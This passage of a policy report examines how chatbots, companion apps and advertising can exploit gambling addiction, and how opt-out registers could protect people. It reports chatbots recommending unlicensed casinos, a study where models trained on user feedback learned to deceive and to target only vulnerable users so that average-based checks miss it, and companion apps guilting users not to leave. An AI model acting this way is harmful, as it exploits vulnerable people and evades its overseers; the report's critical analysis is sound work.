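| Guardian test described by eWeek, 5 chatbots, Britain | Unlicensed casinos | All 5 could be pushed to recommend illegal operators |
| KVA test described by Walsh, 10 assistants, Netherlands | Casinos, in neutral, leading and explicit questions | All 10 named at least one unlicensed operator |
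| Prem and Kshirsagar, 5 chatbots, Texas | Odds and a place to bet on an election | 48 of 50 runs led to a prediction market |

The questions changed from test to test, so these results can't show whether any chatbot improved during 2026. The companies' published replies mostly described safeguards they already had. Microsoft said Copilot had several layers of protection. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and had offered lawful alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with the casinos ChatGPT listed for reporters.

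#### What the question reveals

Tiemo Wölken, a member of the European Parliament, told Investigate Europe that chatbots can act as powerful search engines without the safeguards of ordinary search. But Mertens (2026), in *Google stuurt Duitse gokkers via zoeksuggesties richting illegale bookmakers*, reports that Google's search suggestions lead German bettors towards unlicensed bookmakers. In November, Drimble's *Onderzoek* (2026) described research in which Dutch people who searched Google and Bing for how to end their exclusion could very easily reach unlicensed sites.

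Someone who asks a chatbot how to get off a self-exclusion register, or which casinos don't check it, has probably revealed that they are on it. They have come close to declaring a weakness, at the moment when they are most tempted. The chatbot could respond well without a copy of the register by explaining the official rules on leaving, declining to name casinos, and mentioning a helpline.

The explicit request is an imperfect signal, because a worried parent or a journalist might ask the same thing. But they lose little if the chatbot withholds a list of casinos, as long as it still answers their other questions. The explicit request is therefore easier to handle than the one in the first example, where a recovering gambler asks only how to raise £300 for his rent.

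### Chatbots that hold people's attention

A chatbot may also learn to manipulate people because its training rewards it for doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to do more of whatever earns a high score. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get better feedback.

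When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. To see why training can favour this, suppose an honest answer earns a thumbs-up 60% of the time from all users, while a manipulative one earns it 90% of the time from vulnerable users and 20% from others.

| What the model does | Average approval |
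|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60.0% |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 20% = 21.4% |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.6% |

Selective manipulation earns the highest average approval, but only by 0.6 percentage points, so a company watching that average would have little reason to suspect anything. Random checks might miss it too, since a sample of 50 conversations has about a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. Testers who pose as typical customers would see only the good behaviour.

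Williams and Carroll simulated their users, so the study doesn't show that any public chatbot does this. The models they used are also long out of date. But the incentive doesn't depend on the model, and a more capable one would probably be better at telling who is susceptible. Williams and Carroll caution that further safety training, or using another AI to filter out bad answers during training, may only seem promising.

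#### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The best evidence from products people use concerns companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. The AI model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye message. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and coded them for tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something.

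In five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies, bringing the rate across all six to 31%. Three of the apps carried advertisements, including both Chai and PolyBuzz, so advertising alone doesn't explain the differences.

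The tactics appeared after a very short conversation with a new user, before the app could have learned much about that person. They therefore seem to be default behaviour, unlike the selective targeting in Williams and Carroll's simulations. A default can still do more harm to people who are lonely or already struggle to put the phone down, because they may find a plea to stay much harder to ignore.

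De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In their experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, chose a farewell, and received a randomly assigned reply. The effect size in the table, Cohen's d, is the difference between the results for a tactic and for the polite goodbye, divided by the typical spread between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

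| Companion's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Effect on messages (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | – |
| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 1.31 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 0.61 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 0.67 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 0.53 |
| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 0.43 |

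The hint had a large effect compared with a polite goodbye, but it added less than a minute and a half. Of 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75% said again that they wanted to go, many of them politely. Anger and curiosity helped explain the extra messages but enjoyment did not, so the tactics seem to have held people without giving them something they valued.

The participants were ordinary adults in a single paid session, so the experiment can't show what repeated pressure does to someone with an addiction. Companies also have a commercial reason for restraint, because in a later experiment by the same team, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others.

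A betting site could use the same tactic on a customer who tells its chatbot that they are stopping for the night. Keeping them for an extra minute could mean several more bets. De Freitas and colleagues also cite research suggesting that chatbots can tailor messages to a person's psychology and past behaviour. The most worrying case is a system that uses both the tactic and the tailoring, has learned what works on each customer, and is rewarded in training for deposits, though neither study tested such a system.

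### Advertising inside chatbots

Advertising gives chatbot companies a more direct reason to steer people towards a purchase. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the Netherlands in late August 2026. *Voorlopig geen gokreclames in ChatGPT* (Noeken, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not allow gambling advertisements there for now.

That rule kept licensed Dutch casinos from buying advertisements in ChatGPT, but it does not cover unpaid recommendations in the chatbot's answers. Van der Beek reports that when KVA's researchers tested ChatGPT during the same weeks, it referred them to unlicensed operators in all three series of questions.

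Prem and Kshirsagar note that the two prediction markets that kept appearing in their test have announced deals to integrate their data into results from Google, Perplexity and Grok. A live price with a link beside it may not count as an advertisement, but it can lead someone to a bet just as easily. The chatbots without such a deal also sent the imaginary Texan to prediction markets, so the deals can't fully explain the referrals.

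A ban on one category of advertisement also doesn't cover advertisements for related products. The man who needs £300 for his rent might see an advertisement for a high-cost loan, which doesn't count as gambling under the advertising rules. If he has relapsed, he could spend the loan on his next bet. The system could hold the advertisement back only if it knew about his addiction.

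## What other opt-out lists show: phone calls, email, personal data and guns

A casino honours an opt-out by refusing service, but an advertising platform or a chatbot would have to keep serving the user while withholding certain messages and avoiding certain kinds of profiling. Several American opt-out schemes already work in a similar way, and the best known is more than twenty years old. They differ greatly in how many people use them and how many companies comply.

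### The Do Not Call Registry

Americans who don't want sales calls can add their phone number to the National Do Not Call Registry, online or by calling a free number. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, opened the registry in June 2003, and people registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days. By 30 September 2025 the registry held 258.5 million numbers, according to the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). That is more than three numbers for every four Americans, whereas only about one in seven people with problem gambling has ever self-excluded. Signing up takes a few minutes, and people don't have to admit anything embarrassing, only that they dislike sales calls.

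Registrations also do not expire. Congress abolished the original five-year limit in 2008, before anyone had to sign up again. The FTC now removes a number only if it has been disconnected and then reassigned to someone with a different name and address.

Matching is simple because a phone number either matches or it doesn't. The Kate and Katherine problem at BetStop doesn't arise, and companies download the numbers without names. Telemarketers must remove newly listed numbers from their calling lists at least every 31 days. The first five area codes are free, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Announces Increased Telemarketer Fees to Access the National Do Not Call* (2026) describes this year's fee increases for the rest as modest. In the 2025 financial year, 1,834 organisations paid $17.7 million, an average of about $9,650 each, according to the FTC's *Biennial Report to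 Congress* (2025).

The best evidence that the list reduced calls is old. The FTC's *Annual Report to Congress for FY 2003 and 2004* (2005) cites a Harris survey from January 2004 in which 92% of people who had signed up reported fewer sales calls and 25% reported none. In a second survey, registrants reported an 80% drop. *Implementation of the National Do-Not-Call Registry*, by Congress's auditors at the GAO, called the 80% figure questionable because it relied on people's memory of how many calls they used to get. The FTC had no count from before the list opened. Still, people would almost certainly notice a large drop in calls, and both surveys found that calls fell.

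Illegal callers ignore the list. In the 2025 financial year, people made 2.6 million complaints, 61% of them about robocalls, which play a recorded message. Sales robocalls are illegal without the person's written permission, even if the number isn't on the list. The FTC says internet calling has made it cheap to call Americans from anywhere in the world, and callers can fake the number shown on the screen. Robocall complaints peaked at more than 375,000 a month in 2017, fell to about 92,000 in 2024 and rose again to about 133,000 in 2025.

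The FTC attributes part of the long fall to pursuing the phone companies that carry illegal calls. But in March 2024 a judge dismissed its case against one internet phone provider, citing Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability for what other people send through them. Major phone companies now also offer tools that block or filter suspicious calls, which can stop callers who never check the list. Gambling-blocking software can similarly block sites that never check a self-exclusion register.

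The number of organisations consulting the list fell from more than 73,000 in 2004 to 9,725 in 2025. Some telemarketers have presumably closed or moved to other channels, and some may use a contractor that checks for many clients. Others may just not check the list, and we can't tell from the figures how much each of these explains the fall.

#### Why honest callers have a reason to comply

The Do Not Call list can save a company some of the money it would waste on paying staff to call people who hate sales calls. But a betting company that obeys a self-exclusion register may lose some of its best customers.

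Calls that listed people avoid may reach other people instead. *Privacy and Marketing Externalities* studied this effect using the timing of the registry's enforcement, and found that a 1% increase in first-wave sign-ups was associated with a 3.1% increase in later sign-ups. The study concludes that registrations made other consumers worse off. If an AI opt-out worked the same way, people who had not declared a weakness might see more of the advertisements that others had opted out of.

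The registry also lets a company call a listed person who bought something from it in the past 18 months, or made an enquiry in the past three months, unless that person tells the company to stop. A similar exemption would be disastrous for gambling, because casinos where someone had recently lost his savings could still contact him.

#### The right to sue, and a gap in it

The FTC has filed 173 lawsuits over unwanted calls since 2003 and collected nearly $400 million. That is few cases for a country with billions of illegal calls, but private citizens can also sue. Someone who receives more than one unlawful call from the same company within 12 months can claim up to $500 for each violation (*Noviello v. Adam Wines Consulting, LLC*, N.D. Tex. 2023). One person's claim may not be worth a lawyer's time, but 10,000 claims could be worth $5 million.

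TCPAWorld's *HEAT WAVE* (2026), a law blog post, counts 1,072 class actions under the phone privacy law in the first five months of 2026, up from 850 in the same months of 2025. June had 191, down from 202 a year earlier, according to TCPAWorld's *BALANCED OUT?* (2026). These totals cover every kind of claim under the law, including many unrelated to the registry. A rise in lawsuits could also mean more violations, lawyers more eager to sue, or both.

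A federal appeals court narrowed this right in July 2026. The plaintiffs had received marketing texts from a company selling home sleep tests, even though they had replied "STOP" or joined the registry. In *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, Judge Kirsch (2026) ruled for the court that they could not sue. The law lets people sue over a "telephone call", and the court decided that a text message isn't one. Congress passed the law in 1991, before anyone had sent a text message. Regulators can still act against unwanted texts. *7th Circuit Finds That the Private Right of Action* (McTigue, Slawe and colleagues, 2026) explains that district courts had split on the question, so other courts may disagree with the ruling. The case shows how a right tied to one technology can weaken when marketers move to another.

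### Michigan's and Utah's lists of children's addresses

Michigan and Utah run lists that cover gambling advertisements. Parents can register the email addresses, phone numbers and messaging accounts their children use. Anyone sending advertisements for things children can't legally buy, such as alcohol, tobacco or gambling, must check the list first. Michigan added Snapchat, Instagram and Twitter accounts in 2021. Two years later it added YouTube, TikTok, Discord and Twitch, according to the Michigan Department of State's *Michigan's free digital protection tool expands reach for Internet Safety Month* (2023).

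Adults can also benefit from the Utah Child Protection Registry, which accepts parents' addresses and any other address whose messages a child might see. A father with a gambling addiction could therefore register his own email and, if senders obey, stop casino advertisements without telling anyone why.

Senders never see the list. They convert their mailing lists into scrambled codes and submit them, and the registry removes the matches. Michigan charges 0.7 cents per address checked, according to the Michigan Department of State's *Sender Compliance Information*, so a company with a million addresses pays $7,000 per check. A new registration takes effect after 30 days, so a careful sender would check about monthly and pay $84,000 a year. The secrecy protects children's addresses, but at that price a sender with few children on its mailing list may be tempted to skip the check.

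The penalties are severe on paper. The *Michigan Children's Protection Registry Act* (2004) lets parents, email providers and the attorney general sue for up to $5,000 per message. Offenders also risk up to three years in jail, according to the Michigan Department of State. A child's consent is no defence. A company can send such advertisements to an adult at a listed address only after checking the person's photo identification face to face and getting a signed form. Clicking to accept the advertisements later therefore does not override the registration, which is the protection a recovering gambler would need.

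But the Michigan law exempts intermediaries that only transmit a message, which made sense for an email provider in 2004. On a social media platform, software chooses the audience. An advertiser that asks for "people likely to deposit" never handles the addresses of the children or recovering gamblers who see its offer, so checking a mailing list might not protect them.

*Michigan's ProtectMiChild Registry Expands* (Mathews, 2021) reports that families and schools in Michigan had registered about 900,000 contact points by November 2021. The figure counts every registration since 2005, and one child may have several. A promotional leaflet, *What is the Child Protection Registry?* (Michigan Child Protection Registry, 2025), calls the scheme a success, but nobody seems to have measured whether listed children get fewer of the advertisements it is meant to stop.

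Goldman (2007), in *Utah's "Don't Email the Kids" Registry a "Financial Failure"*, argued that laws like Utah's amount to a tax on legitimate email, because lawful companies pay to check the list and rogue senders ignore it. He wrote that Utah had expected $3–6 million in revenue, but the registry took in $187,224, and 80% of that went to the contractor. Goldman is a law professor who is hostile to the scheme, and the revenue mostly shows that few senders paid. They may have broken the law, or they may have stopped sending the restricted advertisements to Utah, which would count as a success.

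He also reported that a state employee had disclosed four children's email addresses, after the contractor had said such a leak was not feasible. The Utah Legislature requires a warning to families that listing an address may increase the risk that marketers who break the law will misuse it.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a browser setting that added a signal to every page request, asking the website not to track the visitor. The major browsers offered it by 2012, but no American law required websites to obey it, and California required them only to disclose how they responded. When Microsoft decided to switch the signal on by default, advertising trade groups said their members need not honour a choice that users hadn't made themselves. The web's main standards body gave up trying to agree on a standard in 2019. Apple dropped the setting from its Safari browser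 that year, partly because trackers could use the signal to help recognise individual browsers.

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, works in almost the same way. The browser sends a signal asking the site not to sell or share the visitor's data. The main difference is that California and several other states require many businesses to treat it as a valid opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's claims, including that it had ignored the signal. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer such a signal.

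Comparing the two signals is close to a natural experiment, since the technology barely changed while the law did, but Global Privacy Control also makes a narrower request and was designed with privacy laws in mind. The evidence that companies now face penalties is stronger than the evidence that users see different advertisements. Global Privacy Control mainly limits the sale and sharing of data, so a platform can still use what it has observed on its own site to choose gambling advertisements for someone.

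Visitors normally can't tell whether a site has obeyed the signal, but an investigator can check by switching it on, loading the page and recording which outside companies receive data. One investigator can test thousands of sites this way without any visitor having to complain.

### California's deletion platform

Data brokers gather and sell information about people who have never dealt with them directly. An older privacy law has let Californians ask each broker to delete their data, but few did. Close to 150 of about 570 registered brokers reported receiving no deletion requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. Asking hundreds of unfamiliar companies one at a time is even more tedious than self-excluding from every betting shop in town.

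The state's Delete Act replaces those separate requests with one. In January 2026 the state privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). A request takes less than ten minutes and covers more than 600 brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). As in Michigan, the platform scrambles the details people enter. Adding optional details, such as a phone's advertising ID, makes a match more likely.

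The brokers' duties began on 1 August 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* (2026) explains that they must check the platform at least every 45 days. They then have 45 days to delete the person's data, opt the person out of its sale, or determine that they hold no matching record. The whole process can take up to about 90 days, during which a broker could sell a list of likely gamblers many times. JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* adds that brokers must keep suppression lists so that they don't collect or resell the same data again, as they otherwise might after buying their next batch of records.

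CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reports that more than 300,000 Californians had signed up by 2 June. The total had passed 500,000 by 25 August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). Sign-ups have grown rapidly but still cover only about 1.3% of the state's residents. Californians have nearly 29 million phone numbers on the Do Not Call Registry, but that list is 22 years older and addresses a nuisance people notice every week.

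It is too early to judge the effect. Early enforcement included actions against brokers that failed to register, and Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026) reports that the regulator planned to review how brokers handled requests in the first 90 days. Even if every broker complies, the platform doesn't cover data that a casino or a social media company collected from its own users. Brokers may also keep information that the government makes public, such as a bankruptcy notice.

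### Settings for seeing fewer gambling advertisements

Google and Meta both let users ask for fewer advertisements about some sensitive topics, including alcohol and gambling. These settings come closest to what a recovering gambler would want from a social feed. The person doesn't have to join a public register or prove their identity, and the platform can apply the choice when it selects each advertisement. But the companies promise only to show fewer of these advertisements, and the settings depend on the platform recognising what an advertisement is for. An advertisement that presents an unlicensed casino as a harmless phone game may get through.

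There seems to be no public audit of how well the gambling settings work, so the nearest evidence comes from tests of related controls. In 2015, Datta, Tschantz and Datta used automated browsers to test Google's advertising settings and found that some choices changed the advertisements shown. But visiting websites about substance abuse also changed the advertisements without changing the interests listed on the settings page, so users couldn't see or delete the inference that affected what they were shown. In 2022 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, tested YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommended videos. The most effective one prevented less than half of the unwanted recommendations.

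Both tests are old, and the platforms have changed since. An auditor could repeat them for gambling by creating matched pairs of accounts, giving both accounts in each pair the same history of visits to betting sites, and switching the setting on for one of them. If the accounts with the setting on received 20 gambling advertisements for every 100 that the others received, the setting would remove 80%. It would be worth checking who placed the remaining advertisements, because unlicensed casinos might account for most of them.

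### Barring oneself from buying a gun

Outside gambling, the closest parallels to self-exclusion are American laws that let people bar themselves from buying a gun. They are meant for people who fear becoming suicidal and want to make a sudden purchase impossible. Advocates call such a measure Donna's Law, after Donna Nathan, whose daughter campaigned for it. Washington's took effect in 2019, Utah and Virginia followed in 2021, and Delaware became the fourth state in August 2024, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence.

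In Washington, a person files a form with a court clerk, in writing or online, and shows photo identification. According to the Washington State Legislature, they can name a relative or a therapist for the authorities to contact if they try to buy a gun. BetStop's support persons, by contrast, hear about changes to the exclusion but not about attempts to bet.

Hardly anyone has signed up for the gun lists. Bearing Arms (2022), a gun advocacy site that opposes such laws, quotes local newspapers' figures of 13 people in Washington by July 2020 and five in Utah in the list's first 14 months. Washington's figure is about one resident in 600,000. Yet The Trace (2020) reports that in a 2016 survey of 200 psychiatric patients in Alabama, about 46% said they would be willing to join such a list.

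Saying yes to a researcher is much easier than finding a form and filing it with a court, so the 46% probably overstates demand. But 13 people is so few that low demand is unlikely to be the whole explanation. None of the bills pending in early 2020 set aside money for publicity, and many people who might have wanted the ban had probably never heard of it. If doctors offered the form during appointments, patients would be answering the survey's question with a real ban at stake, and the number who accepted would show how much of the gap comes from poor publicity.

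According to the Washington State Legislature, the FBI told the state that the waivers couldn't be entered in the national background-check system unless state law made them a legal prohibition. A voluntary request may therefore never reach the database that gun sellers check, even after the state has accepted it. The lists have too few people on them for anyone to measure whether they have prevented deaths, though even a list with 13 names could have saved someone.

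### What separates the lists that worked

| List | Must companies obey? | Would the person notice a breach? | Who can sue or penalise? | Uptake | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Call | Yes, most sales callers | Yes | Regulators and people called repeatedly | 258.5 million numbers | Fewer calls, in 2004 surveys |
| Michigan and Utah children's lists | Yes, senders of adult advertisements | Often | In Michigan, the state, parents and email providers | About 900,000 contact points in Michigan by 2021 | None independent |
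| Do Not Track | No | Rarely | Nobody, for ignoring it | No reliable count | Widely ignored |
| Global Privacy Control | Yes, in some states | Rarely | Mainly state authorities | No reliable count | Penalties, but no measured change in advertisements |
| California's DROP | Yes, registered data brokers | Rarely | CalPrivacy | Over 500,000 people | Too early |
| Platform settings | Mostly a voluntary promise | Sometimes | Rarely anyone | Not published | Little |
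| Gun self-bans | Yes, dealers | Yes, if a sale goes through | State authorities | 13 in Washington by 2020 | Too few people to measure |

The Do Not Call Registry is the only one of these lists with direct evidence that people got what they asked for. Companies have a legal duty to check it, and checking is cheap. People notice a violation when the phone rings, and they have a financial reason to sue. Websites had no legal duty to obey Do Not Track, which caused most of its other weaknesses. For example, catching a website that ignored it achieved nothing.

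Michigan's list has most of the same advantages on paper, and its damages are ten times as high, but there is no comparable evidence that it works. Checking costs more there, fewer people have signed up, and an offending email may come from a sender beyond the reach of Michigan's courts. The Do Not Call Registry has the same problem with robocallers. A right to sue is useful only if the victim can identify the company and the company can pay.

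There are too few lists, and only one clear success, to tell how much each feature contributes. Visibility is probably the hardest feature to reproduce for AI. A man who sees a casino advertisement in his feed doesn't know whether the platform picked him because of his addiction or showed it to everyone who likes football. If the platform has only recorded that he is likely to deposit, he sees nothing. California's regulator faces the same difficulty with data brokers, because people can't easily find out when a broker has failed to delete their data.

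Inspectors can make up for some of this, as with Global Privacy Control, by testing systems from the outside or examining their records. But detection then depends on a small number of officials looking for violations, rather than on millions of people who would notice a ringing phone. A company that expects few inspections may decide that a violation is worth the risk, like a betting company that lets excluded customers back in.

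## How an opt-out register for AI and advertising could work, and where it would fail

Nobody seems to have built or formally proposed a register that lets people bar AI systems from exploiting an addiction. The closest scheme is AdStop, an Australian opt-out register for betting advertisements. Parliament approved it in August 2026, but it has not opened yet. Any description of how an AI register would work therefore rests on design choices and inference, although gambling schemes provide some useful figures.

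### AdStop and earlier proposals

AdStop should let people opt out of betting advertisements across online platforms with a single request. Senet's *Australia's gambling advertising reforms* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the regulator ACMA will run it and a levy on betting companies will fund it. AdStop adds to the "triple lock", under which, from 1 January 2027, an online service may show betting advertisements only to people who have logged in, are over 18 and can opt out on that service. Mitic's *ACMA Details Triple Lock Rules for Wagering Ads* (2026) reports that ACMA has issued guidance on these conditions. Operators that fail to display the opt-out prominently face stronger penalties, according to The Straight's *AdStop heads key wagering reform as bookies warn of offshore risk*.

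The hardest parts of AdStop's design are still undecided. Senet lists as open questions how it will work across platforms, what information people will have to give and when it will open. The communications minister, Anika Wells, expects ACMA to have it running within a year, citing the experience of building BetStop (Michael West Media, *Labor digging deep to meet gambling register rollout*, 2026). The government added AdStop to its bill at the last minute, despite a Senate inquiry's warnings that it would be ineffective (Evans, *Australian government pushes last-minute opt-out gambling ad register despite inquiry warnings*, 2026).

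Websites and apps rarely choose their own advertisements. The Weekly Cybers (2026), a newsletter on Australian digital policy, points out that advertising brokers' software picks them in real time, using the price each advertiser will pay and cookies that identify the viewer. The software would have to check the register before picking a betting advertisement, and it may not recognise a viewer who blocks cookies. AdStop also covers only advertisements, so it probably won't stop a chatbot from recommending a casino in an ordinary answer.

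The Betting and Gaming Council, the trade body for British betting companies, proposed something similar in 2023. It wanted social media platforms to help keep direct marketing away from the 300,000 people then on Gamstop, and said this was impossible without the platforms' cooperation (PoliticsHome, 2023). Gamstop's *Limiting gambling content and ads on social media* still advises people to change their Google and Meta settings separately, which suggests that no shared scheme followed.

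AI companies already face opt-out lists for training data. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) describes a "Do Not Train" registry for people who don't want AI trained on their work, and text files that website owners can use to ask AI companies not to crawl their sites. The original version of these files has no enforcement mechanism, though the big search engines have historically respected the requests. None of the AI versions had been widely adopted by 2024.

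### What the person would declare

In the simplest version, a person would choose a category, such as gambling, and how long the opt-out should last. They wouldn't have to give a diagnosis or a reason, and the register could confirm their phone number or email address with a one-time code. Not asking for an identity document would make sign-up quicker and leave less data for a thief to steal. It would also let someone with brief access to another person's phone enrol them as a prank, but the victim would lose only some advertisements and an AI agent's help with betting.

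A single yes-or-no choice may be too crude. One person may want no gambling advertisements but still want to ask a chatbot about tonight's odds, while another may feel an urge to gamble just from seeing the odds. The form could offer a "no promotion" level, which bars advertisements and unprompted suggestions, and a stricter "no access" level, which also bars an AI agent from quoting odds, naming a casino or placing a bet. More choices would fit people better, but the record would reveal more about each person.

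Some weaknesses would work poorly as categories on an opt-out register. Software can recognise most casino advertisements, but loneliness can come up in any conversation, so a system can't avoid it the way it avoids a product. A ban on particular tactics, such as companion apps pleading with users not to leave, would probably protect lonely people better than an entry on a register.

### Three ways to carry the declaration

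With a central list, a person registers once and each company checks its users against the list. British gambling companies must check every day and whenever a customer tries to log in, according to GAMSTOP. The ban still applies if the person switches to a new phone. But each company needs contact details to compare with the list, and inconsistent records can fail to match, as happens with BetStop.

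Instead of joining a register, a person could switch on a signal that their phone, browser or account sends with every request, as Global Privacy Control does. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, proposes an opt-in "trustworthy child flag" in device operating systems. A similar flag for addiction would need no name or phone number, so it could protect someone who hasn't logged in. But the person could switch it off during an urge unless the device locked it for a fixed period, and it would reveal their addiction to every site they visited, including unlicensed casinos.

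The third option is a credential, a digitally signed statement from a trusted issuer such as a charity or a public register. The person's own AI assistant holds it and shows it to other services when necessary. For example, a shopping assistant could ask a retailer's agent to leave out offers tied to gambling, and present the credential as proof that the request is binding. Cryptographers can make a credential look different each time it is shown, so two retailers can't link their records. The assistant can withhold it from a site it has no reason to trust. The scheme fails if the person opens another assistant that doesn't hold the credential, or if the company that runs the assistant earns money from gambling referrals.

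| | Central list | Device or account signal | Credential held by an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work logged out? | No | Yes, if the device sends it | Yes |
| Does it work on a new device? | Yes | Only if tied to an account | Only if the assistant moves too |
| Is it hard to undo on impulse? | Yes | Only with a lock | Only if the person can't use another assistant |
| Who can learn of the declaration? | Every company that checks | Every service the person contacts | Services the assistant selects |

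A mixture of a list, a signal and a credential would probably work best, and one sign-up could set up all three. Betting companies can use the list because they already have to identify their customers. Advertising platforms could rely on the signal, and AI agents on the credential.

### Why hashing contact details is weak

Thieves may want a list of people with addictions, so a register might scramble the phone numbers before sharing them. The usual method is hashing, which uses a formula to turn each number into a fixed-length code. The same number always gives the same code, and the formula is impractical to run backwards. A platform could hash its own users' numbers and check which codes are also on the register's list.

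Hashing the phone numbers on the register doesn't hide them, because there are so few possible numbers. British mobile numbers start with 07 and have nine more digits, so there are at most a billion. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can work through all of them in about a second. Anyone who holds the hashed list can then match each hash to its phone number.

A slower formula offers limited protection. If each hash took a thousandth of a second, one processor would need about 11.6 days to try every number, but a thousand rented processors would finish in about 17 minutes. The register could mix a secret value into each number before hashing, which would stop outsiders from doing this. But every company that does its own matching would need the secret, and one leak would undo the protection. Email addresses are more varied, but an attacker can start with the many real addresses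 exposed in past data breaches.

Senders upload scrambled versions of their mailing lists to Michigan's children's registry, which removes the matches, so the registry doesn't have to hand out its own list. But a sender could still see which contacts were removed by comparing its mailing list before and after.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two organisations find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. One common version has four steps:

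1. The register and the platform each choose a secret number.
2. Each uses a public formula to convert its phone numbers into large numbers, then scrambles those with its own secret.
3. They exchange the results, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own secret. The register sends the platform's list back in the original order.
4. Any phone number on both lists has now gone through both secrets and gives the same result either way. The platform looks for these identical results and sees which of its users they belong to.

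Each side scrambles a number by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by a large prime. A small example with the prime 23 shows that the order doesn't matter. Suppose a phone number converts to 6, the register's secret is 5 and the platform's is 7. If the register goes first, 6⁵ leaves a remainder of 2, and 2⁷ then leaves 13. If the platform goes first, 6⁷ leaves 3, and 3⁵ also leaves 13. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secrets from the results.

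The platform can no longer try a billion phone numbers on its own computer, because it doesn't have the register's secret. It could still invent a billion users and submit their numbers, so the register would have to verify that the numbers belong to real accounts and limit how many each company can check.

Private set intersection hides everyone who isn't on both the register and the platform's user list, but the platform still learns exactly which of its users have declared an addiction. Better cryptography can't prevent this as long as the platform needs that information to decide whom to protect.

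### The flag identifies the people it protects

A casino could use such a record to target advertising at people who are likely to have a gambling problem, even if the register held no scores or diagnoses. In the Swedish survey by Håkansson and Komzia, 75 of the 135 people who had self-excluded (56%) scored 8 or more on the PGSI, which indicates problem gambling, compared with 123 of the 1,359 other gamblers (9%).

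The 56% figure is probably too high for a register of advertising opt-outs, because the register would also attract people who are just tired of betting advertisements, and because the survey left out self-excluders who had stopped gambling. Even so, a flag that only doubled a casino's chance of finding a heavy loser would be worth paying for.

BetStop already tells betting companies which customers have excluded themselves, but these companies answer to a gambling regulator and need the information to refuse those customers. An advertising broker or a shop's AI agent only needs to know which offers to leave out, not that someone has an addiction.

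### Making the flag less revealing

One remedy is to bundle categories, so that a single flag covers gambling, alcohol, high-cost loans and perhaps other things without showing which one the person wants to avoid. Suppose a million people set the flag, 100,000 of them because of gambling. If 56% of those 100,000 have problem gambling, and 2.4% of the rest do (the rate among British adults), then 77,600 of the million have it, or 7.8%. The bundled flag would be far less useful to a casino than a gambling-only flag, where the figure is 56%, but the rate would still be about three times the average.

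Bundling also makes the protection less precise. Someone who only wants to avoid casinos would lose wine offers too, and an AI agent that couldn't tell which category applied would have to be careful about all of them. The user could still tell their own assistant the real reason, while other companies saw only the bundled flag.

Switching the flag on by default would hide people better, because a flagged user would be someone who hadn't changed the setting. People who switched it off would stand out, and some of them would be relapsing gamblers. Someone with an addiction would therefore also need a lock that kept the flag on for, say, a year. If the lock were stored only on the person's device, other companies would see the same flag that most people send.

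The most thorough remedy is a check that hides its result from the company that asks. An advertising platform could send a phone two advertisements, one for a casino and one for shoes, and the phone would show the shoes if its owner had opted out. The platform would know only that it had sent both. It would have to bill advertisers from totals across many phones, because a report from each phone would reveal whether its owner had opted out. Clicks would still reveal a little, since a person who clicks on the casino advertisement evidently hasn't opted out.

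This doesn't work as well for a conversation. If a chatbot declines to name a casino, the chatbot's operator can see the refusal in its records. Running the chatbot on the person's own device would avoid that. Otherwise, the operator would have to keep those records away from its advertising systems, and auditors would have to check that it did.

### The duty on advertisers, feeds and AI agents

Platforms as well as advertisers should have a duty to withhold advertisements from people on the register. In June 2026 someone in Britain searched for "help with gambling" and saw an advertisement for a list of casinos with "Mega Bonuses", according to the ASA, the country's advertising regulator. The advertiser, an affiliate called Smart Gravity, had a list of search terms meant to keep the advertisement away from vulnerable people, but the regulator found that this safeguard was not robust enough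 (SBC News, 2026). In October it upheld a complaint against another company, Optival, as Evans (2026) describes in *ASA upholds complaint over betting affiliate ad targeting self-exclusion search*.

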